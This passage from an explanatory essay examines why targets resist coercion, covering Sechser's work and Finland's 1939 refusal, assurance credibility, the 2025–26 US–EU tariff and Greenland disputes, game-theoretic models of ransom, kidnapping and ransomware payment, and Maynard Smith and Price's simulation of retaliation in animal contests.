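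All these figures assume that the coercer won't return after a fight. If the coercer might return with probability f, and the target would then pay 4, fighting costs 7 + 4f. In the first case, fighting is better only if r is more than 75 percentage points above f, so the target should pay if r and f are equal.

A concession may make further demands more likely. Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* models negotiations in which an offer to compromise leads the other side to think it could extract even more. States in the model sometimes make such offers anyway, and this kind of signalling often lowers the chance of war, so compromise can be worthwhile even when it invites a further demand.

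### Goliath's Curse

States usually threaten much weaker states, yet these threats often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains this by the target's fear that yielding will invite further demands. A target that yields loses what the coercer demanded and also harms its reputation, because it now looks easier to coerce. A coercer that recognises this harm can compensate for it by demanding less or offering something in return, and then even a target that cares about its reputation will yield. But Sechser argues that military strength contributes to information problems, which make a coercer more likely to underestimate the harm to the target's reputation and offer too little to compensate for it.

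The running example suggests how this could happen. Let r be the probability, in the target's view, that yielding leads to a second demand for 4. The reputation cost is then 4r, and the target yields if the first demand plus this cost is no more than 7. A weak coercer that could barely make one threat is unlikely to return, so every target's reputation cost is close to zero and the coercer has little room to misjudge it. A strong coercer could easily return, and only the target knows how much it fears this. A trusting target might put r at 10%, which makes its reputation cost 0.4, while a suspicious one might put r at 90%, which makes it 3.6.

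If the coercer assumes that the target is trusting, it will demand as much as 6.6. A suspicious target would then lose 10.2 by yielding, so it fights. The coercer could have avoided the fight by demanding 3.4, or by demanding 6.6 and giving back 3.2 in some other form. A coercer that intends to stop may be especially likely to make this mistake, because it knows the target has nothing to fear. Stronger coercers also do more harm to the target in a fight, so they fail more often only if their misjudgements outweigh this advantage.

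In a later book chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser gives a second reason why strong coercers fail. His model has two possible disputes, each over something worth 1. In each, the coercer demands a share, and the target either accepts or fights a war for the whole. The coercer doesn't know whether a war would do the target little harm (a "tough" target) or a lot (a "weak" one).

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1. War reduces the payoff by 0.1 for the coercer, 0.1 for a tough target and 0.3 for a weak target. The second dispute counts half as much as the first because it may never arise. In a single dispute, a tough target expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so it would give up at most 0.6. A weak target expects 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so it would give up at most 0.8.

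A weak target is harder to coerce when it expects a second dispute. If it yields to a demand that a tough target would refuse, the coercer learns that it is weak and demands 0.8 next time. If it fights, the coercer believes it is tough and demands only 0.6. Fighting lowers the second demand by 0.2, which is worth 0.1 to the weak target now, so it refuses any first demand above 0.7.

The coercer can therefore demand 0.6, which both types accept, or demand 0.7 and risk a war with a tough target. With these numbers, it takes the risk if it thinks the target is less than 50% likely to be tough. If the coercer grows stronger, so that it wins 60% of wars, its own cost falls to 0.05 and the target's costs rise by a fifth, it takes the risk whenever it thinks that probability is below about 59%. If all initial beliefs about the target are equally likely, the chance that the first demand fails rises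 from 12.5% to about 17%.

The coercer in the chapter accepts more wars because bolder demands bring it more on average, so a failed demand is not a mistake on its part. A high failure rate among strong coercers could therefore come from either misjudged fears or deliberate gambles.

The chapter also identifies a concession that doesn't harm the target's reputation. If the coercer demands only 0.6, tough and weak targets both yield, so the coercer can't learn from the surrender which type it faces. Treisman's model of appeasement had the same feature. Coercers also ask for less when they think the target is tough, so their demands succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve.

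### Finland's refusal in 1939

In both works, Sechser uses the Soviet–Finnish crisis of 1939 as an example. Stalin thought Germany might one day attack the Soviet Union, and Leningrad lay close to the Finnish border. The Soviet government wanted a naval base on the Hankö peninsula, islands in the Gulf of Finland, anchorage rights in Finnish ports, and a new border on the Karelian Isthmus, the strip of land between Leningrad and the Finnish city of Viipuri. In October it also demanded that Finland destroy all its fortifications on the isthmus, according to Quillette's *Stopped Cold* (2021).

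Granting that last demand would have made any later one harder to refuse. The Finns had also seen Czechoslovakia surrender its fortified borderlands to Germany in the autumn of 1938, only for Germany to occupy the rest of the Czech lands less than six months later.

Soviet negotiators spent months trying to find out how much Finland would give up. Sechser reports that at one point they pointed to a map and kept asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns understood the purpose of the question and refused to cooperate. Finland made counteroffers and Stalin moderated some demands, but he did not believe the Finns would dare to stand up to Soviet power. Sechser concludes that each side overestimated its bargaining position.

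The Red Army invaded Finland on 30 November. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in a little over three months, and the Finns destroyed large numbers of Soviet tanks and aircraft. But about 70,000 Finns were killed, wounded or captured, and Finland had to ask for peace. It gave up around a tenth of its land, which was more than the Soviet Union had originally demanded, and more than 400,000 people left their homes in the ceded territory.

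Finland therefore lost more by refusing than it would have lost by meeting the original demands. Whether refusing was a mistake depends on what Stalin would have done after a concession. Sechser notes in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* that Stalin went to war to install a puppet government as well as to take territory. But Stalin's aims after Finland refused don't show what he would have wanted if Finland had agreed.

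The closest comparison is with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union also threatened in 1939. All three let in Soviet garrisons that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed them the next summer. This supports the Finns' fears, but the Baltic states were easier to occupy, and Stalin may have had different plans for them from the start.

Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union in 1939–40 may have helped it when the two countries fought again. Finland joined the war on Germany's side in 1941 and accepted an armistice in 1944 after the Red Army broke through, but the Soviet Union did not occupy it. History Today's review of Kimmo Rentola's *How Finland Survived Stalin* suggests that the first war gave Stalin a lasting admiration for the Finns. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, an article on Finland's relations with Moscow, argues that Finland had leverage over the terms of its post-war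 neutrality only because it had fought well.

Other writers see a case for conceding. The historian Geoffrey Roberts, in *Dare to Appease*, credits the armistice of 1944 with averting an occupation and ending needless destruction, though he agrees that Finland made the decision from strength as well as weakness. *Finland Did Not Win*, an opinion piece, goes further and argues that Finland thrived because it was realistic after defeat, and that people overrate its heroism in 1939. The cases for conceding and resisting are compatible if Finland's concessions in 1944 lasted because Stalin knew what losses he would risk by demanding more. Stalin had other reasons for restraint, such as the risk in 1940 that Britain and France would intervene, so nobody can say how much Finland's record of fighting contributed to its survival.

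### The record of 210 threats

Testing whether strong coercers generally fail requires more than a single crisis. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a territory, and threatened military force if it refused. The dataset leaves out deterrent threats, which matters here because some scholars think only giving in to compellent threats invites further demands.

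Sechser counted a threat as successful only if the target complied in full with the main demands without being forced to.

| Coercer's position | Threats | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 59 (36.2%) |
| Did not | 47 | 28 (59.6%) |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 6 (18.2%) |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 (45.8%) |
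| All threats | 210 | 87 (41.4%) |

Coercers that outspent their targets succeeded much less often than those that didn't. Goliath's Curse predicts this, but several other explanations would produce the same figures.

Weak and strong states choose their targets differently. A weak state will usually threaten a stronger one only if it has good reason to expect success, perhaps because the stronger state cares little about what is at stake. A strong state can make threats with less assurance of success. The 47 threats by states that spent less than their targets may therefore have been unusually likely to succeed. The dataset may also omit some easy successes by strong states, because it excludes demands that a coercer only hinted at and cases in which the coercer seized something before making any demand.

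Strong states may also ask for more. A state that demands a government's resignation will probably fail more often than one that demands a fishing ground, even if its targets don't fear a later demand. The percentages don't account for this difference. They also count partial compliance as failure, even when a strong state demanded a great deal and got most of it.

Some threats in the data were probably never meant to succeed, since a government that wants a war may issue a demand as a pretext. The cases also aren't fully independent. Japan appears as a coercer 28 times, mostly because of its repeated threats against China and other neighbours in the 1930s. Sechser presents these comparisons as first tests that cannot replace an analysis with several variables.

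Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tests the mechanism more directly with a dataset of more than 200 threats. If targets resist because they fear further demands, they should yield more readily to a coercer that will struggle to make more. As predicted, coercers less able to start future challenges succeeded more often. Targets were more likely to resist a coercer that was nearby, had attacked them before or could send its forces far from home.

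This is better evidence than the comparison of military budgets, because a coercer's closeness and reach should, by themselves, make its threats more frightening and its targets more likely to yield. But past attacks could also make a target resist out of hatred, and we cannot tell what leaders feared from records of what their states did.

### Promising to stop

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro measured those fears directly. Like Schelling, they argue that a coercer needs a credible assurance of restraint as well as a credible threat. More power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so, because a coercer that would probably win a war has more to gain from making another demand.

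A small calculation shows why the overall effect of power is uncertain. Suppose complying costs the target 4 and the threatened harm costs 7. The target thinks the coercer will inflict the harm with probability t if it refuses and with probability a even if it complies. Refusing costs 7t and complying costs 4 + 7a, so the target should comply only if

t − a > 4/7

or about 57 percentage points. With t = 80% and a = 10%, the difference is 70 points and the target complies. If the coercer becomes so strong that t rises to 100% but a rises to 50%, the difference falls to 50 points. The target should now refuse, although it is certain that the coercer will carry out the threat.

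On this account, a target may resist even if it has no hope of impressing the coercer. If the coercer will make intolerable demands in any case, the target gains nothing by complying and may as well defend what it has. Cebul and colleagues think this explains resistance more simply than Sechser's theory, in which the target fights to build a reputation and so needs the coercer to learn from the fight. A target that considers a larger conflict inevitable only has to be right about the coercer's intentions.

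A powerful coercer can make its assurances more believable by earning a reputation for restraint, which means keeping its bargains and making no further demands of those who complied. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, who took no Austrian territory after defeating Austria in 1866 and later used treaties to persuade other powers that Germany wanted no further gains.

To test the theory, the researchers surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise China's claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens to pressure nearby American forces if the United States refuses. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over other islands or had gone back to demand more.

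When China was stronger, respondents' belief in its threat rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and their belief in its assurance fell by about 0.2. When China had kept its agreement with Vietnam, belief in its assurance rose by about 0.3 points, but belief in its threat hardly changed. This record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

Greater power also made respondents less willing to resist, so on balance it helped the coercer, which is the opposite of the pattern in the historical data. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent thought China was only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more convincing. When a threat is already fully believable, extra power might only make the assurance less believable. The experiment did not test this, and its respondents risked nothing by refusing.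 It does show that people are more willing to give in when they expect a coercer to keep its word.

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which a coercer strengthens its threat in ways that weaken its assurance. Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even after complying. The coercer may have made other demands at the same time and use the same punishment to enforce them. Another coercer may punish the target independently. The concession may also reveal something new, as when a government admits to a secret weapons programme and gives its enemies further grounds for threats.

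A coercer can reduce each of these fears. It can lift part of the punishment in return for part of what it wants, show that it controls allies who might spoil the deal, or disclose what it already knows about the target, so that the target reveals nothing new by confessing. Pauly studies these methods in disputes over the nuclear programmes of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran.

Libya's case also shows how long an assurance may need to last. Muammar al-Gadhafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances against regime change before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government. Cebul and colleagues write that this arguably broke those assurances.

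### Tariffs and Greenland, 2025–2026

Governments can make the same kind of demand with economic threats. In the summer of 2025, the United States threatened the European Union with a 50% tariff. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, negotiated it down to 15% in Turnberry, Scotland (Euronews, 2026). The EU put its retaliatory tariffs on hold for six months.

In January 2026, before the six months were over, Trump threatened eight European countries, six of them EU members, with new tariffs because they opposed an American takeover of Greenland. The tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February and rise to 25% on 1 June. Added to the existing 15%, they would bring the total for the six EU members to 40%, most of the way back to the 50% that the EU had made concessions to avoid. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Greenland Threats Reopen Tariff Wounds in Europe* (2026) concluded that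 "No deal is ever final."

The sequence is consistent with the fear that concessions invite further demands, but it does not prove that the first concession caused the second threat. Trump had wanted Greenland for years before the Turnberry deal, and might have made the same threat even if the EU had retaliated in 2025. The second demand also concerned territory instead of trade, so Europe's willingness to accept a tariff was little evidence of whether Denmark would give up Greenland. The case is stronger evidence about whether assurances hold, because the new tariffs would have broken an agreement that was only months old.

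European governments were now less inclined to yield. The German and French finance ministers said publicly that they would not give in to blackmail. The EU could let its suspended tariffs take effect on 6 February. It could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law it had never applied. Insurance Journal's *Trump’s Greenland Threat Puts Europe Inc Back in Tariff Crosshairs* (2026) describes the law as allowing limits on American firms' access to public contracts, investment and trade in services. The United States exports more services to the EU than it imports from there, so such limits could hurt it more than tariffs on goods.

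Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank in Brussels, urged the EU to be ready to retaliate with these measures. Buti and Bertoldi (2026), in *Europe Should call Trump's Bluff on Greenland*, also argued for resistance. They thought the few dozen European soldiers sent to Greenland had already made an American military operation politically riskier. The soldiers could not have stopped an operation, but American forces would have had to take allied troops prisoner.

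By 26 January the dispute had led to an arrangement on Greenland. Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from Trump’s Greenland tariff threats?* (2026) praised European governments for speaking mildly in public while signalling clearly that they would retaliate strongly if necessary. The outcome is consistent with successful deterrence, but the timing alone cannot show how much the prospect of retaliation mattered. Bruegel also warned that the Turnberry agreement could still unravel over other disputes, such as one over the EU's regulation of digital services.

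## Ransom: when one victim's payment puts others at risk

Paying a ransom can lead to demands on other people rather than on the payer. A family that pays a kidnapper may get its relative back, and the kidnapper's next demand goes to a different family. The same often happens with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand money for the key. Paying may therefore be the best choice for each target but leave targets as a group worse off.

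### What one payment costs everyone else

Suppose criminals can attack any of 100 similar firms. A firm that is attacked can pay a ransom of 4 or refuse and lose 10 rebuilding its systems, so paying saves it 6. Suppose also that each payment leads to 0.8 extra attacks on average, because it funds the criminals and encourages others to try. These attacks fall on the 100 firms at random, and their victims pay too, which leads to more attacks. The first payment therefore produces 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4 extra attacks, which cost their victims 16 in total.

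The firms together lose 20 if the first victim pays and 10 if it refuses. Extra attacks account for 16 of the 20, but the first victim's own share of that 16 averages only 0.16. It pays because it would lose 4.16 on average by paying and 10 by refusing. If all the extra attacks were going to fall on it, it would refuse.

Refusing isn't always better for the group. If each payment leads to k extra attacks, where k is below 1, the total loss when victims pay is 4/(1 − k). This is more than 10 only if k is above 0.6. At k = 0.5 the total is 8, and the firms are better off if victims pay. In general, refusal is better for the group if

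k > 1 − ransom/loss from refusing

So the case against paying depends on how many attacks a payment causes, and on how badly refusing would hurt the victim.

### Selten's kidnapper

A kidnapper gains no money by killing a hostage, so it isn't obvious why a family should pay. Selten, who described the chain-store paradox, proposed an answer in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) restate his model step by step in *Kidnapping model*. The kidnapper decides whether to seize someone and then demands a sum D. The family offers C, which may be less than D. The kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage, and the police catch the kidnapper with probability q either way.

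| Outcome | Kidnapper gets | Family gets |
|---|---|---|
| No kidnapping | 0 | 0 |
| Release, kidnapper escapes | C | −C |
| Release, police catch kidnapper | −X | 0 (it recovers the ransom) |
| Killing, kidnapper escapes | −Y | −W |
| Killing, police catch kidnapper | −Z (at least as bad as −X) | −W |

A kidnapper who considers only these payoffs always releases the hostage, even for nothing. Selten therefore assumes that a low offer may provoke the kidnapper into an irrational killing, with probability

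a(1 − C/D)

where a is between 0 and 1. A full payment removes this risk, and an offer of nothing raises it to a.

Let W = 100, a = 0.25 and q = 0.2. A family that offers nothing has a one-in-four chance of losing 100, an average loss of 25. If it pays a demand of 25 in full, it loses the money only if the kidnapper escapes, so its average loss is 20. The highest demand the family will meet in full is

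aW/((1 + a)(1 − q))

which is 25 in this case, and the kidnapper does best to demand exactly that. If the kidnapper demands 35, the family's best offer falls to 10, and the hostage has an 18% chance of dying.

Kidnapping is profitable if aW/(1 + a) is greater than qX, which with these numbers means X must be below 100. If the police double their chance of catching the kidnapper to 0.4, X must be below 50, so fewer people will find kidnapping worthwhile. But the kidnapper's best demand rises from 25 to about 33, because a family that is more likely to recover its money is willing to pay more. Iqbal and colleagues also let the chance of capture depend on the hostage's fate. If the police are more likely to catch kidnappers who release their hostages, perhaps because freed hostages can give evidence, a kidnapper may have a rational motive for killing.

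If kidnappers were certain that no family would pay, kidnapping would bring them only losses in this model, and they would stop. Every family would gain if all families could commit to refusing. But once a kidnapper has taken someone, that person's family faces an average loss of 20 if it pays and 25 if it doesn't. The model contains only one family, so its payment harms nobody else, but in reality kidnappers estimate what the next family will pay partly from what earlier families paid.

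### When a pledge never to pay fails

Governments can try to make this commitment for everyone by declaring that they will never negotiate. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988), Lapan and Sandler ask when a government would want to bind itself in this way. Sandler and Arce summarise the game in *Terrorism & game theory* (2003). The government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that an attempt to take hostages will fail. The terrorists then decide whether to make an attempt. If they succeed, the government decides whether to concede.

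But the government doesn't know beforehand who the hostage will be. Suppose conceding would do it 10 units of harm, including the damage to its reputation. If refusing would do 5 units of harm, it keeps its pledge. If the hostages are so important that refusing would do 30, it concedes. Terrorists who foresee this can win a concession by seizing someone that important, even if they believe the government would generally keep its pledge.

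Sandler and Arce name four conditions under which the pledge would work. Terrorists must believe it, the government must know in advance what refusing will cost, terrorists must gain only from concessions, and security must be good enough to prevent successful seizures. To illustrate the last two conditions, suppose terrorists gain 20 if they take hostages and win a concession, lose 2 if they take hostages and the government refuses, and lose 5 if they fail to take hostages. If half of all attempts fail, trying is worthwhile when the chance of a concession is above about 32%. If 80% fail, terrorists can at best break even, even if a concession is certain. But if publicity turns the loss of 2 from a refusal into a gain of 6, and half of attempts fail, terrorists gain 0.5 on average even with no chance of a concession.

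Governments have broken such pledges. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985–86, and in 1974 Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot. Sandler and Arce think it would take something like a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment to stop a government from breaking its pledge. A government that expects many later incidents has more reputation to lose by conceding, so it has some reason to hold firm even without such constraints.

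A pledge not to pay ransom may also bind only some of those who could pay. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, explains that American policy binds the government but leaves families and companies free to negotiate. In the 1970s Argentina's government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas kidnapped corporate executives instead. Their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's Tupamaros had to rob about 30 banks to raise $1 million, which Argentine guerrillas could get from a single kidnapping.

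### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brazil's experience suggests that meeting kidnappers' demands can put others at risk. In September 1969, urban guerrillas seized the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to free him. The guerrillas kidnapped a Japanese consul general the following February, the German ambassador in June and the Swiss ambassador in December. The government released 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government made no concessions. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the suppression of the groups responsible.

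The main statistical evidence for refusing concessions comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The study covers kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 and uses a model that looks for changes in the rate of incidents. It compares three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly make concessions. The last two groups overlap.

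| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the EU | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole study period. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner 2016), Sandler says that a government that gives in is "essentially trading one for one". If so, a concession saves one hostage but leads to the capture of another, and it also rewards the kidnappers.

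Americans were the most frequent victims in the data, with 84 kidnapped since 2001, so these estimates don't mean that Americans were safer than the French. Sandler claims that more Americans would have been kidnapped if their government had paid. Concessions also weren't assigned at random. A group that grows stronger may both win more concessions and kidnap more people, which would make concessions look more harmful than they are.

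Other researchers found no sign that paying ransoms puts a country's own citizens at particular risk. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001, of whom 225 were American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British. It found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. These totals don't account for how many people from each country were living or travelling in dangerous places. But a 2015 study of jihadist kidnappings by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which Jenkins discusses, also found that nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages more than who was taken, and that kidnappers often took whoever was available.

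The two sets of findings may be compatible. If kidnappers seize any foreigner they can find and hope the hostage's government pays, a French ransom puts Americans at risk as well. A comparison between nationalities would miss this harm because it affects all of them. Loertscher and Milton acknowledge that ransoms may encourage terrorist groups to expand their operations.

There is better evidence that refusing to pay endangers people who are already hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but 33% of British and 25% of American hostages. Part of the gap probably reflects jihadists' hostility to the United States and Britain. Even so, New America points out that 12 of the 16 deaths of French hostages in its data came after France began taking a harder line in 2010.

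### Ransomware payments and repeat attacks

Ransomware has made the problem of paying ransoms much more common. According to *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), victims who refuse to pay may lose data permanently and take a long time to recover, while those who pay aren't guaranteed a full recovery and remain exposed to later attacks. Lost business often costs far more than the ransom. As in Selten's model, the size of the ransom depends largely on the victim's circumstances. Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) agreed that payments depend more on a victim's finances, backups and insurance than on the attacker's sophistication.

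The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network collects reports of ransom payments from banks and other financial firms. In December 2025 it reported payments of about $1.1 billion for 2023 and $734 million for 2024, although the number of incidents hardly changed. These totals exclude unreported payments. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes a further fall in total payments in 2025, even though attacks rose by nearly 50% and the average payment increased because criminals were concentrating on high-value targets.

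Attacks have increased while total payments have fallen, which shows that a fall in payments doesn't necessarily reduce attacks quickly. Payments may still encourage attacks, since attacks might have increased even more if victims had kept paying as much as before.

If victims who pay are attacked again, as security companies often warn, paying may not be the cause. Suppose 100 firms have weak defences and 100 have strong ones. Criminals attack 60% of the weak firms again and 20% of the strong ones, whether or not they paid. Weak firms are also less able to recover on their own, so 80% of them pay, compared with 20% of strong firms. As a result, 52% of the firms that paid are attacked again, compared with 28% of those that didn't, even though paying had no effect on the risk.

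| | Firms that paid | Firms that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | 80, of which 48 attacked again | 20, of which 12 attacked again |
| Strong defences | 20, of which 4 attacked again | 80, of which 16 attacked again |
| Total attacked again | 52% | 28% |

Payers suffer nearly twice as many repeat attacks, although paying has no effect at all. To find out whether paying causes repeat attacks, researchers would need to compare payers with refusers who had similar defences, wealth and attackers. Even a perfect comparison would miss the harm to other firms, which is the main argument against paying.

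### Sharing the cost of refusal

Refusing to pay protects others but leaves the victim who refuses worse off, so each victim would rather someone else refused. Sandler and Arce analyse a similar problem in which two governments face the same terrorists. If either government acts against them, both gain 4, but the one that acts also loses 6. If both acted, each would have a net gain of 2. But each does better by not acting, whatever the other does, so neither acts and both get 0. If one government is the terrorists' favourite target and gains 8 from its own action, it will act even if the other does nothing. A very large potential victim may likewise have reason to refuse even if no one else does.

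In the 100-firm example, the group could instead make refusal cheaper for the victim. If the other 99 firms together contributed 7 towards the victim's recovery, the victim's loss from refusing would fall from 10 to 3, and it would no longer want to pay the ransom of 4. Each contributor would give about 0.07 and avoid an average loss of 0.16. But a firm that contributed nothing would be almost as well protected, so the arrangement needs membership rules or compulsory fees.

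Insurance can make victims more or less likely to pay, as *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* found using a game-theoretic framework and interviews with 65 professionals. If a policy covers the ransom but not the damage from refusing, the firm in the example will pay. If it covers 7 of the damage and none of the ransom, the firm will refuse. An insurer that covered all 100 firms would prefer the second policy, because it would also have to cover the later attacks. An insurer with only a few of the firms as clients would bear little of the cost of those attacks and might prefer to settle quickly.

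### A group's reputation for helping its members

*Reputation and Cooperation in Defense* (Hugh-Jones and Zultan, 2012) shows how even selfish people might help defend one another without an insurer or a law. In the model, an attacker picks a random member of a group of N people. Another random member can help the victim, but the helper loses an amount that varies from one attack to the next. Without help, the victim loses A and the attacker gains A. With help, both amounts are smaller. After each attack, the attacker can stay or move to another group, but can attack any one group only a limited number of times.

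Members of a few groups always help, while members of the rest help only if it benefits them. The attacker can't tell the groups apart, so the selfish groups can gain from looking loyal, much as a weak chain store gains from looking tough. If the maximum number of attacks is large, the attacker leaves after seeing one victim receive help. If a member fails to help, the attacker knows that the group is selfish and keeps attacking, and nobody helps again.

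A selfish member will therefore help, as long as nobody has yet failed to, if the cost is no more than about

δ/(1 − δ) × A/N

This is the value of avoiding a 1/N chance of being the victim in every later attack. With A = 10, N = 100 and δ = 0.99, a member will give up as much as 9.9 to help a stranger, almost as much as it would to prevent an attack on itself. With δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9. A member may help even if the victim gains less than the helper gives up, because the helper benefits from driving the attacker away. The proportion of truly loyal groups can be as small as we like.

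A single failure destroys the whole group's protection, which makes free-riding less tempting here than in Sandler and Arce's game but also makes cooperation fragile. Hugh-Jones and Zultan predict that people under threat will help only if others have helped, and will help less if the attacker can't see them helping. They use the model to explain why people in England formed vigilante groups and joined clean-ups during the 2011 riots, and why the calls for donations stopped soon afterwards. Anger or sympathy could also explain much of this.

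Firms facing ransomware could build a similar reputation by publicly restoring one another's systems. But the model assumes that members and the attacker all see whether someone helped. If a firm secretly pays a ransom, the criminals learn that some members pay, while the other firms, unaware of the payment, may keep refusing and suffering the losses.

### Legal bans and the case against them

If the authorities can enforce a ban on paying ransoms, firms that refuse need not worry that others are secretly better off for having paid. In the example, paying saves a firm 6, so the expected penalty must be above 6. A fine of 20 with a 40% chance of detection is enough, because it costs a payer 8 on average. But a hospital that would lose 50 by refusing will still pay and try to hide it, which deprives the police of information and lets the criminals threaten to reveal the payment.

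If a ban does make everyone refuse to pay, each remaining attack does more harm. A typical firm then loses 10 per attack instead of 4, so it benefits from the ban only if attacks on it fall by more than 60%. For the hospital, they must fall by more than 92%. The ban might achieve this if criminals were convinced that nobody would pay. While criminals are still testing whether victims will pay, the victims least able to withstand an attack suffer most of the harm.

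Exempting such victims would protect them from that harm but also show criminals whom to attack. In July 2025, the British government instead announced plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure, to give criminals less reason to attack essential services. Criminals might then turn to private firms, as Argentina's guerrillas did, so a fall in attacks on hospitals would not show that the ban had reduced attacks overall.

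Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers for a time, but according to Jenkins, the bans had little apparent effect. Jenkins adds that such laws may drive negotiations underground, and that many people would find it repugnant to prosecute a family for trying to save a relative.

Jenkins considers arresting kidnappers and destroying their gangs more effective than any rule about payment. In the United States, families routinely pay kidnappers, often with the FBI's help, yet the high chance of capture and severe punishment keeps such kidnappings down. In Selten's model, this corresponds to making qX so large that kidnapping isn't worthwhile even if every family pays. This is harder to do with ransomware, because the criminals can work from countries that won't arrest them.

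## How natural selection can favour retaliators

Families, firms and governments can anticipate the consequences of resisting. Snakes plan much less, and bacteria not at all, yet some of them also fight back when attacked. Natural selection can spread this behaviour but, as in the deterrence game, individuals that wouldn't fight back do just as well as retaliators once attackers are rare.

### Why animals hold back in fights

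Male snakes of many species wrestle without biting. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but don't strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species, because all-out fighting would injure too many animals. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, thought this inadequate, since natural selection works mainly through advantages to individuals. A snake that bit its rivals should win more mates and leave more biting offspring, unless the rivals bit back. They suggested that such retaliation stops biting from spreading.

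To test the idea, they simulated contests between two equally strong animals that take turns. On each turn, an animal can use a conventional tactic such as wrestling, use a dangerous tactic such as biting, or retreat. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then has to retreat. The animals score points that stand for reproductive success. The winner gets 60 points, and an animal loses 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch. Uninjured animals also get up to 20 points for the time and energy they save in a short contest.

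Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- A *Mouse* never uses dangerous tactics and retreats as soon as its opponent does.
- A *Hawk* always uses dangerous tactics, and stops only when it wins or suffers a serious injury.
- A *Bully* uses dangerous tactics against a conventional opponent, but reverts to conventional ones if the opponent fights back and retreats if it does so again.
- A *Retaliator* fights conventionally unless its opponent uses a dangerous tactic, and then responds in kind.
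- A *Prober-Retaliator* behaves like a Retaliator but tries a dangerous move 5% of the time. It keeps going if the opponent doesn't respond in kind, and otherwise returns to conventional tactics.

The five strategies make 15 pairings, and the computer ran 2,000 contests of each. Each row of the table represents a population made up almost entirely of one strategy, and the figures in the row are the average payoffs that each of the five strategies would get in that population.

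| Population | Mouse gets | Hawk gets | Bully gets | Retaliator gets | Prober-Retaliator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawks | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bullies | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliators | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliators | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

In a population of Mice, a Hawk or a Bully scores 80 while the Mice score 29, so aggression spreads. In a population of Hawks, the Hawks average −19.5 because they keep injuring one another, while a Mouse scores 19.5 by running away at once. Bullies also do badly against Hawks, but better than Hawks do against each other. In a population of Bullies, a Hawk scores 74.6 and the Bullies only 41.5.

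In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator gets 29 from a contest with another Retaliator, while a Hawk gets −18.1. Only a Mouse does as well as a Retaliator. In a population of Prober-Retaliators, a Retaliator does slightly better than the residents, and the other three strategies do worse. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the population would come to consist mainly of Retaliators and Prober-Retaliators.

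A Retaliator that meets a Hawk averages −22.3, the lowest figure in the table, and would have done far better to run. Retaliators still succeed, because Hawks can't prosper among them and so remain rare.

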